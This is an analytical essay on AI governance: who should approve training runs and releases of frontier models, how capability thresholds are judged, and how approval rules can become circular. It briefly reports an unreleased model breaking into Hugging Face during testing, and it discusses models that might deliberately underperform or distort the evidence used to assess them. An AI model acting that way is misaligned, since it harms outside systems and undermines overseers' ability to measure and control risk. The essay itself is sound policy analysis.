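# Who should approve an increase in AI capability when the increase itself raises the stakes

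## The decisions, the approvers and the thresholds

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, must repeatedly decide whether to make a model more capable and who may use it. Several leading developers have published rules for these decisions. Under these rules, as in banks and hospitals, greater risks require approval from a more senior person or body. This principle is hard to apply to AI because nobody can fully measure what a model can do until it exists.

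OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026. A few days of tests had shown large advances in programming and hacking in Astra, a model it was still developing. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of ability at cyberattacks, the highest level in its own safety policy. It had rated its earlier models no higher than "High". Somebody had approved the training that gave Astra these abilities before the test results existed.

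### From pretraining to release

Developers build a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next piece of text or code in an enormous dataset, adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model practises tasks such as repairing a program or finding a fact on the web. A grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. These tasks often require the model to run code and use tools, so it can do damage during training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI counted frontier RL runs among its highest-risk work because they can combine advanced abilities with access to sensitive systems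 and networks.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers can evaluate the finished model and also checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that defines the Critical level, staff run automated tests with a warning score fixed in advance. They may then conduct "deep dives" with human experts or outside laboratories. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better tools and techniques may later enable it to do more.

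Four decisions punctuate this process: to start a training run, to continue it, to use the model inside the company, and to release it.

The people who approve a training run can only extrapolate from smaller or older models, because the new model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. They are also committing a lot of computing power, and nobody will want to accept later that it was wasted.

Once the run is under way, the developer has partial results and can keep going, slow down or stop. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that in August 2026 it paused RL training on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks. It held back its largest planned RL run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. A month later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any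 frontier RL run. Ideally these documents would amount to safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now.

Internal deployment means that a company's own staff and systems use a model, before or without any public release. It is easy to overlook because the public doesn't see it, but a model that helps write a company's code may have wide access to that company's systems. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused internal deployment of a new model, built to work for long stretches, after failures that its earlier evaluations had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation, introduced for Astra, that comes before any internal use and tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

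Finally, a developer can release a model in stages and restrict who gets its riskiest abilities. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. If a developer later lets customers train a model further on their own data, publishes the weights or adds major features, the model may be able to do more than it could when the developer last tested it. Under the Preparedness Framework, such changes can call for a fresh review.

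The people who approve the start of a training run settle much of what the model will be able to do, but they know the least about it. The people who approve the release know far more, but by then the ability exists, and a thief could steal it or the model itself could misuse it. OpenAI's 2025 framework concentrated on the late decisions. Its examples of occasions for review are all new or changed deployments, some of them internal. It covers development mainly when forecasts point to a severe risk before release, in which case the company picks a checkpoint to assess. By November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was treating research and internal deployment as stages with their own safeguards. Those for research were sandboxes, which cut a model off from other systems, and those for internal use were alignment tests and close monitoring.

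### Thresholds and the if-then rule

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of rules for identifying, judging and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. Such a policy relies mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards or a decision by someone more senior. A safeguard is a measure that makes harm less likely, often while leaving the ability in place. For example, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, limit access to vetted users, or guard the weights against theft.

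OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. Both concern "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An ability is High if it significantly widens an existing route to such harm, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent.

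In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks for attackers, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

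If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it and suitable security while developing it. If a model reaches Critical, the safeguards must also cover development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet that standard.

This form is attractive because people who disagree about the danger can still agree on the rule. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help to build a biological weapon gives up little by promising precautions in case it does. The drawback is that the rule depends on somebody determining whether the condition holds, which has become harder. In a February 2026 note on one of its own thresholds, for automating AI research, Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, wrote that confidently ruling it out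 was "becoming increasingly difficult".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a trial version of its framework, which already limited deployment or development by level of risk, according to the summary in AGORA's catalogue of AI policy documents (*OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*). In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve that have done so. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, describes the policies as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European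 Union.

The action required by the "then" has changed over time. Anthropic at first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. METR lists conditions for halting development among the elements that such policies share. But Anthropic dropped its own pause commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, arguing that a developer who stops alone falls behind less careful rivals. It kept the safeguards it already had and turned some of the more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version but came to view it more favourably, particularly because it also commits Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. The loss of the pause commitment still concerned them, though less than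 it did other critics, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

### The ladder of approvers

An if-then rule specifies what a developer should do, but does not by itself establish who decides that a model has crossed the threshold, or that the safeguards are good enough for work to continue. Developers usually divide this authority through a hierarchy. At the lowest level, the research team that runs the training takes routine steps on its own authority. Above it, an internal safety group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation to the chief executive, who decides. The board of directors oversees the chief executive and may be able to reverse the decision. OpenAI's framework follows this pattern. Anthropic has an additional body near the top, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has no financial stake in the company and elects directors.

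Government is outside the company and, in principle, has authority over it. What it can do depends on the law, and its role may be modest. In the Astra case, OpenAI planned to have government agencies help test the model, which gives them much less power than asking their permission would.

In such a ladder, a decision right is the recognised power to approve, refuse or reverse a given step, and escalation means passing a decision to a more senior or more independent approver. Real policies can be vague about both. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, found that company frameworks sometimes lack "clear decision authority".

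The case for having senior people approve large risks predates AI. A branch manager can approve new furniture but not a merger, partly because senior people don't have time to review everything, and partly because a higher approver should see things that a lower one can't or would rather not. A research team that has spent months on a model wants to finish it, and someone further from the work finds it easier to refuse. The team also thinks mainly about its project, while a chief executive has to consider the whole company, and a government has to consider people who might suffer from a cyberattack and have no say in the company's decisions. If a release goes badly, directors, courts or voters can also hold a chief executive or a minister to account much more easily than a group of forty engineers.

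These benefits do not grow evenly with rank. A chief executive outranks the internal safety group but may have a larger stake in a launch than anyone else at the company, so escalating a decision can make it less independent. Escalating it further within the company does not bring in an outside view either. Williams and Freund make a related point about Anthropic's published risk reports. The company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it will in effect be "grading its own homework" except in the narrow cases that call for outside review.

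More senior approvers also tend to have little time to decide. After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded one night that Astra might be Critical, and it told the public the next day. A board that meets every few months cannot work at that speed without special arrangements. In the monitoring system that OpenAI described that August, staff who receive a top-priority alert about a model's behaviour should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These short deadlines are a good reason to let less senior people stop an activity than those who can approve it.

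Higher-level approvers also have less technical knowledge. A director who has to judge whether a set of hacking tests shows a Critical ability will probably rely on a summary written by someone at a lower level. The director's independence is then worth less than it seems, because the people under review have chosen much of what the director reads. Outside experts can help if the board has the means to consult them and the time to listen.

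Even an approver with time, expertise and independence needs to know when there is a decision to make. This is easy for a merger, because the price is in the contract before anyone signs. It is manageable for a release, because the developer can test the model before asking for approval. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require board sign-off before deploying models above a certain capability level, and they expect the cost to be relatively low. If the same rule applied to training, the board might not learn that its approval was needed until the run had produced the model.

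Developers can use a forecast in place of the missing result, but such forecasts have been wrong before. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model (not Astra) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The company had matched its oversight to the model it expected, and approvers who rely on a forecast can make the same mistake.

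In an outcome-dependent approval scheme, who should approve a step depends on what the step produces. The research team is entitled to approve a run that produces an ordinary model, but someone far more senior should approve one that produces a Critical model. Nobody can be sure at the moment of approval which kind the run will produce, so nobody can be sure who should approve it.

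## Why approval that depends on the outcome can become circular

Suppose a developer requires the board to approve any training run that will produce a model at or above a set capability threshold, and lets the research team approve other runs alone. The team has to know how capable the model will be to find out whose approval it needs. But it can only learn that by doing the run, which it can't do without approval.

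The rule is consistent, because every run has a right approver who can be identified by measuring *c* afterwards. But people can follow a rule only if they have the facts it depends on when they act. If the team goes ahead and *c* turns out to be above *T*, the team has approved something it had no right to approve. The board can then ratify the run or order the team to delete the model, but it can no longer decide whether to make the model, and the company has already paid for the computing.

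Real rules come close to this circularity. In August 2026 Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said that the company's requirements for safe development "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. This approach is sensible as long as the company sees the risk in time.

Even after the run, the developer may not know clearly how capable the model is. Developers used to show that a model was below a threshold by pointing to hard tests that it failed. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how this was becoming difficult by early 2026, because models were doing so well on the available tests, including METR's Time Horizon suite. A developer can then establish that capability *c* is at least some value, but not that it is below the threshold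 *T*. A rule that only covers capability being below the threshold or not gives no answer in that case.

### Five different problems

People can mean at least five things when they call such a scheme circular. Only two of the five are really circles.

One is the problem just described, that the result is unknown when approval is due. This is a true circle, but a shallow one, because it starts from an ordinary gap in information of the kind every investor faces. The gap becomes a circle only because the rule makes permission depend on the missing fact. If the company rewrites the rule to depend on a forecast, the circle disappears, although the result is still unknown.

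A different problem, a conflict of interest, arises when the person who would lose authority does the classifying. For example, a head of research might be allowed to approve runs below *T* and also decide which runs are below *T*. Each time they classified a run as above *T*, they would lose the right to decide on it. This is not circular, because the head of research may be perfectly able to measure or forecast *c*.

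Lawyers have an old maxim against this, *nemo iudex in sua causa* (no one should be judge in their own cause). In the leading English precedent, Bonham's Case of 1610, a college of physicians claimed the power to fine and imprison people who practised without a licence. Chief Justice Coke objected that the college's officers were acting as both judges and parties.

The maxim that no one should judge their own cause is weaker in practice than it sounds. Vermeule's *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012) lists American institutions that routinely break it. Many legislatures set their own members' pay and draw their own districts, and many agencies write rules, prosecute people under them and then decide the cases. Federal judges rule on motions to remove them from a case for bias. Counsel's *When should judge not be judge* points out that a judge deciding whether they would be judging their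 own cause is already doing so, and advises putting the objection to a different judge if at all possible.

But a party could object to the different judge as well. Vermeule quotes the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who argued that without "a literally endless chain of appeals" some person or institution will always have the last word, including on the acceptability of its own view. So a developer can't remove every conflict by adding another approver. Vermeule thinks the designer of a rule should ask whether a conflict is avoidable and, if it is, whether avoiding it is worth what would be lost. Avoiding a conflict often means losing expertise, because the people with a stake in a decision tend to know most about it.

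An AI company can mostly avoid the conflict over classification. Somebody must have the final say on whether a model is above *T*, but it needn't be the person whose authority shrinks if the answer is yes. The researchers can supply the evidence and let others decide. American law similarly separates federal agency staff who investigate and prosecute from those who adjudicate, although it exempts agency heads.

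Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a trigger that is open to this conflict. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the company's risk reports and decide what follows from them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must also approve a report if "marginal risk analysis" plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, that is, if the company relies on the argument that its models add relatively little to the risk from everyone else's. The same officer makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, and so would help decide whether to share their own power of approval. The board and the LTBT receive every report after its approval, so they could object.

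The other trigger requires Anthropic to obtain outside review when a report covers highly capable models and is so heavily redacted that outsiders couldn't judge its conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the LTBT can each make that finding about redactions, so none of them can block it alone. However, the company still decides whether a model counts as "highly capable".

A scheme can also fail because many small steps each stay below the threshold, even if everyone is honest and every measurement is perfect. The rule has a gap in what it measures, which a company can close by measuring from a different starting point.

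If the people whom a threshold binds can also raise it, it binds them only for as long as they agree with it. This is a more serious conflict of interest than biased classification, because it can undo the remedy for any of the other problems. It is also harder to avoid, because somebody has to be able to amend a policy about a technology that changes every few months, and an independent body may not stay independent of the people who created it. Vermeule gives the example of Arizona, where in 2011 the governor and state senate removed the chair of the commission redrawing electoral districts.

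Delay is a partial remedy. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, members of the US Congress can vote themselves a pay rise, but it takes effect only after the next election. A company could likewise let a higher threshold apply only to runs that nobody has yet planned. (Anthropic's own arrangement is that the chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT.)

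The last problem is that some of the evidence may come from the system being judged. A model might help to write the tests, analyse the results or summarise them for the board, and it might deliberately perform badly. This is the other case where the reasoning is truly circular. The company trusts the evidence because it believes the model is too weak or too well behaved to distort it, but that belief rests on the same evidence. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers whose models can automate AI research consider whether much of their key evidence is suspect for this reason. The problem shrinks as the company depends less on the model for evidence, and independent evidence removes it.

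As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is above *T*, and that a test never flags a model below *T* but misses one in ten above it. If the model passes, the chance that it is above *T* drops to about 2.4%. If a model above *T* can instead get through the test half the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 11%, but the test report would look the same.

### Routing by what might happen

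Sending each run to whoever should approve its most likely outcome is a poor rule, although it avoids the circularity by using a forecast in place of the missing result.

In another invented example, each run has a 20% chance of reaching *T*. Each run will most likely stay below *T*, so the research team approves every one. Over three runs, the chance that at least one reaches *T* without the board's approval is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Over ten runs, it is about 89%. These figures assume that the runs are independent. If one unknown fact about the training method determined the outcome of every run, the chance would be 20% however many runs there were.

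The forecasts may also be too low. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, so extrapolating from an older trend would tend to underestimate the next model. If the true chance in the example were 35% per run, the most likely result of each run would still be "below", but the chance of at least one crossing in three runs would be 73%.

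The trouble with this rule is that it treats both kinds of wrong guess as equally bad. Let *p* be the chance that a run reaches *T*, *H* the harm that the higher review is expected to avert if it does, and *E* the cost of the review, which is mostly delay and senior people's time. Sending the run to the board costs *E* whatever happens. Leaving it with the research team costs nothing if the run stays below *T* and *H* if it doesn't, which is *p* × *H* on average. So the company should escalate when

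*p* × *H* > *E*

or, equivalently, when *p* is greater than *E*/*H*. If *H* is 50 and *E* is 2, in whatever unit, the company should escalate any run with more than a 4% chance of crossing. The runs in the example, at 20%, are well over that. Leaving one with the research team has an expected cost of 10, five times the cost of the review. In the testing example, a model with a 2.4% chance of being above *T* could stay with the team, while one with an 11% chance should go to the board.

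*H* includes only the damage that the review would be expected to prevent. If a dangerous model would do 500 units of damage and the board has a one in ten chance of preventing it, *H* is 50. If the board approves everything, *H* is zero and escalation is never worthwhile under the formula. That is correct, since the review would achieve nothing, but the company would do better to fix its board.

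A company that uses capability scores can express the same rule as a safety margin. Suppose the errors in its forecasts of *c* are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 points. A run whose forecast is 14 points below *T* then has a 4% chance of reaching *T*. If *T* is 100, the company should escalate every run with a forecast above 86. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers often leave out such margins, even though regulatory documents call for them.

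It also finds that developers tend to judge each risk separately and rarely set out how to add them up. This can matter a lot for routing. Suppose a run has a 3% chance of crossing a threshold in each of three fields, such as biology, hacking and AI research, and *H* is 50 in each. No field alone justifies a review that costs 2, because 3% of 50 is 1.5. Together the three come to 4.5, which does justify it, because the board needs to hold only one review.

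Deciding on the basis of what might happen has precedents. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives this figure as an example of a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Engineers can estimate both before anyone boards the plane. AI developers have moved some way in this direction. By December 2025 OpenAI was assuming that its new models could pose a High risk, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*. An acceleration that Anthropic expects can meet its threshold for automated AI research, as can one that it observes.

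Koessler and colleagues are wary of relying on risk estimates for AI, because there is little data on past incidents and nobody understands the systems well. They recommend that companies mainly use capability thresholds for now, and let risk estimates inform big decisions but not determine them. For example, they suggest that a company could notify the board or a regulator when the estimated risk is too high, and perhaps give them the power to veto. The best argument for *p* × *H* > *E* seems to be that an estimate too unreliable to decide whether a run should go ahead may still be good enough to decide who should review it. If the estimate is too high, the company does an unnecessary review.

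The company still needs a way to estimate *p*. One option is computing power, since a developer knows roughly how much a run will use before it starts. Koessler and colleagues call it a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter. Another option is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the RL that comes afterwards. It would therefore be of limited help in deciding who should approve a large RL run.

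### How small steps add up

Suppose a company sends a training run to the board only if it expects the new model to score at least 10 points more than the last one. The board approves a model that scores 40, and the next six models each add 9 points.

| Model | Score | Gain over the last model | Gain over the last model the board approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 58 | 9 | 18 (board reviews) |
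| 3 | 67 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 76 | 9 | 18 (board reviews) |
| 5 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 94 | 9 | 18 (board reviews) |

Under the company's rule, the board reviews none of these hypothetical models, although the sixth scores 54 points more than the one it approved. This can happen without anyone planning it, since a lot of progress comes in small improvements. If the company instead measures from the last model that the board itself approved, the board reviews every second model, assuming it approves each one it reviews. No model can then score 10 points above the last one the board approved without another review.

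The formula *p* × *H* > *E* has the same weakness if the company applies it to each step separately. Suppose a run with a 20% chance of crossing *T* is split into six equally risky parts. Each part has a chance of about 3.7%, just under the 4% cutoff, so the research team could approve all six. The remedy is again to count the risk from the board's last approval. The first two parts together carry a risk of about 7%, so the second part would go to the board. Splitting a run can be useful, because the team can test the model between parts and lower its estimate if the results are reassuring. But it should lower the estimate only as far as the tests can rule out a high *c*.

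The table also makes scores look more reliable than they are. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that there is no scale of AI capability on which a point always represents the same amount of improvement, the way a degree on a thermometer always represents the same change in temperature. A nine-point gain near the top of a test might be a much bigger improvement than a nine-point gain in the middle. A company that uses a points rule should probably add a cruder rule that needs no scale, such as a board review of every third model or at least every six months.

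### Why not send everything to the board?

If every run went to the board, most of these difficulties would disappear. Nobody would have to forecast *c* to find the right approver, nobody could keep a decision for themselves by classifying it as minor, and small steps couldn't accumulate without review. This might not be much work for the board. Koessler and colleagues think the risks could largely stem from a small number of decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model, and a board could handle a few of those each year.

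But developers also restart runs, train finished models further and give them new tools, and any of these can increase capability. A board that had to approve every such step would have little time for each and might start approving them out of habit. Suppose a company takes 100 steps a year, five of which cross *T*, and the board has 40 hours to review them. If it reviews everything, it has 24 minutes per step. Say it then catches 5% of the crossings, or one every four years. If the company sends only the ten steps it considers riskiest, the board has four hours for each and might catch half of the crossings it sees. If four of the five crossings are among those ten, it would then catch two a year.

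I chose those numbers to favour selection.

If 24 minutes were enough to catch 40% of crossings, reviewing everything would also catch two a year, and the result wouldn't depend on which ten someone chose.

There is little evidence on how quickly senior review becomes routine. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit, cites court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board. Kolter testified that the committee had "sort of formally requested" a delay twice and had often asked for more information. So it doesn't approve everything automatically, but two requests for delay are weak evidence of how closely it examines the rest.

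A quick check on every step can limit the full review to a few of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, under which the company runs in-depth tests if preliminary ones cannot rule out a hazardous ability. Vermeule describes a similar arrangement in local tennis tournaments, where players call their own lines in the early rounds and referees appear only for the last ones. The organisers assign referees by round, which they know before the match, rather than by how close the match turns out to be. An AI company could likewise always send its largest runs to the board, along with any run that gives a model new access to sensitive systems. It would then need *p* × *H* > *E* only for the remaining steps.

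For those steps, somebody still has to supply *p* and *H*, and often it will be the people who want to go ahead. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this problem with risk thresholds in general. A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that the risk it found is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, which is easy to defend because the subject is uncertain.

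A low cutoff gives some protection against understated estimates. With a true *p* of 20% and an *H* of 50, a team could halve both numbers and the product would be 2.5, still more than the review costs. To avoid the board by understating *p* alone, it would have to report 4% or less. Under the rule that follows the most likely result, a team that privately put the chance at 55% would only have to write down 49% to avoid the board.

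*H* is easier to manipulate, because nobody can check how much harm a review would have averted. A company could therefore fix *H* and *E* in advance for each type of run and estimate only *p*. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in more assessors, including outsiders, and splitting a risk into separate events so that no one person estimates the whole risk. For a biological attack, one person might estimate a model's effect on whether someone thinks of the attack, another its effect on acquiring the material, and a third its effect on releasing the weapon.

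The board can also record the forecasts and compare them with the results. If a team forecasts a 3% chance of a crossing for each of ten independent runs, the chance of at least one crossing should be about 26%. If the true chance is 20% per run, the chance of at least one rises to 89%, and more than one is likely. The board would then have good reason to distrust the team's forecasts, but it would have learned this from runs that it should have reviewed.

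## Who decides that a capability threshold has been crossed

Once a model exists, its developer can test it and rely less on forecasts. But somebody still has to decide whether the test scores mean that the model has crossed a threshold, and deciding that it has can commit the company to months of work on safeguards. At Anthropic and OpenAI, people inside the company make that decision, and the rules leave them a lot of discretion.

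### From test results to a finding

Before any testing, somebody has to decide which models need a full assessment. Under version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed. It did a new assessment if "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, had grown at least fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had built up. Measuring from the last fully assessed model stops small steps from adding up unnoticed, and the six-month rule works even if the compute measure is wrong.

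OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework applies. If OpenAI fine-tunes a model it has already placed below High, the new version usually needs nothing extra unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown a lot.

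The testers then try to find the most the model can do. Both companies' rules call for testing versions that rarely refuse requests, since refusals would hide what the model can do. How hard the testers try is partly up to them. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models. But a capable model can score as low as a weak one if the testers don't try hard enough, so anyone reading the results has to know how the testers got them.

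After the tests, the two companies follow similar steps.

| Step | Anthropic (policy of July 2026) | OpenAI (framework of April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Written report | Internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months | Staff compile a Capabilities Report before each covered deployment |
| Advice | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders, criticise the draft | SAG reviews the report and can ask for deeper tests |
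| Finding | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | SAG, subject to a final decision by the chief executive or a delegate |
| Check afterwards | Board and LTBT receive the report | Board can reverse the decision |

Neither company decides by test scores alone. OpenAI sets warning scores in advance, but SAG weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that it could not yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations would determine whether a model had passed a threshold. Relying on judgement makes sense because tests go out of date within months, and an expert may notice that a model failed one for a silly reason. But outsiders find it much harder to check a judgement than a score.

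At Anthropic, the same two people decide whether a threshold has been crossed and what to do about it, so they bear the consequences of their own finding. OpenAI separates the two roles a little more through its Safety Advisory Group, but the chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without waiting for it.

Anthropic partly makes up for this by letting more people see the evidence. At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, and they can raise concerns anonymously. The LTBT can also request an outside review and must approve the choice of reviewer. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. These people can embarrass the company if it makes an implausible finding, but they can't make the finding themselves.

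### Acting on proof and acting on doubt

The evidence often leaves it unclear whether a model is above a threshold, so the result depends on what the company does when it isn't sure. It can tighten its safeguards only once somebody has shown that the model is above the threshold, or it can tighten them unless somebody has shown that the model is below it.

Suppose two companies run the same tests and agree that there is a 30% chance that a model is above a capability threshold. The first company tightens its safeguards only when it is at least 90% sure that the model is above the threshold, so it changes nothing. The second tightens them unless it is at least 95% sure that the model is below the threshold, so it tightens them now.

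These standards set cutoffs of 90% and 5% for *p*, the chance of a crossing, like the 4% cutoff for sending a run to the board when *H* was 50 and *E* was 2. Safeguards usually cost more than a board review, so the right cutoff for them may be higher than 4%. But it would have to be much higher to justify waiting for proof, at least where a mistake could help someone make a biological weapon.

Whether a company waits for proof that a model has crossed a threshold also determines who has to produce the evidence. If it does wait, anyone worried about the model has to supply that proof, and the company can avoid adding safeguards by testing badly. If it instead adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out a crossing, anyone who wants to avoid them has to show that the model is below the threshold, so the company has a reason to invest in better tests.

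A company may treat a model as above the threshold whenever it cannot show otherwise. As models become too capable for the available tests, the company will end up classifying every new model this way. The classification then no longer distinguishes models that might be dangerous from those that certainly are. If the safeguards are expensive, the company will also be tempted to declare a model safe on weak evidence or to rewrite the threshold.

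Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could make the case that the model hadn't. To keep a model under its ordinary protections, the company had to show that it had identified the main ways someone could misuse the model, and that tests gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that realistic attackers couldn't get much more out of the model than the testers had, and to forecast how far results might improve before the next round of testing.

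In May 2025, Anthropic said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use these weapons. Anthropic said it had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4. It therefore released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

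Anthropic had foreseen this situation in a footnote to its policy, which described a possibly "substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but the company couldn't rule out the risk. Anthropic could act on doubt in this case because it had protections ready to switch on. Without them, the policy would have required equally strong interim measures. If those were impossible too, Anthropic would have had to withdraw the model, or delete its weights if it couldn't secure them.

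A company that assumes a model has crossed one capability threshold still has to show that it hasn't crossed the next. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, but it still had to assess whether the model needed ASL-4 protections, and concluded that it did not.

OpenAI's framework mixes the two standards. A plausible chance that a model has crossed a threshold is enough to bring it under review, but the framework doesn't state how sure SAG must be before finding that it has. In practice, OpenAI has sometimes acted while unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, as it did with Astra.

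### The Opus 4.6 finding

By February 2026, it had become harder to rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached AI R&D-4, the threshold at which a model can do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. If it had, Anthropic would have needed to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model that pursues the wrong goals and explaining how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level.

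Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded in the same notice that ruling this out took assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage for Opus 4.6. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to do this for every later model that was clearly more capable.

This was a compromise between the two standards. Anthropic did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, without finding that the model had crossed it. The work probably matters more for safety than the formal finding. But a company that finds it increasingly hard to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold could treat the model as above it, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4. Doing so here would have added little burden, because the other requirement at AI R&D-4 was ASL-3 security, which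 Anthropic already had.

The evidence for the finding was thin. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that it came mainly from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The sample was also small. If one in ten of the company's researchers thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would have about a 19% chance of including none of them. The respondents also worked for the company that the finding affected.

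METR also objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. A model that couldn't replace any researcher might still save each one half a day of work every day. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood in late April and one that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make. Outside review can therefore improve the published argument, though this review came more than two months after the finding.

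### Twice the speed

Anthropic's current threshold does cover a speed-up short of full automation. Under the policy of July 2026, Anthropic considers the threshold met if it determines that either of two things is true. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has several conditions:

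- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the normal rate. It has to be double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Much of the doubling could plausibly come from AI doing research or engineering work, and not from other causes such as more staff or more computing power.
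- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The definition sets different standards of proof. Automation only has to plausibly explain the doubling, but Anthropic has to "determine" that the threshold is met. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat a threshold as crossed unless it could show otherwise.

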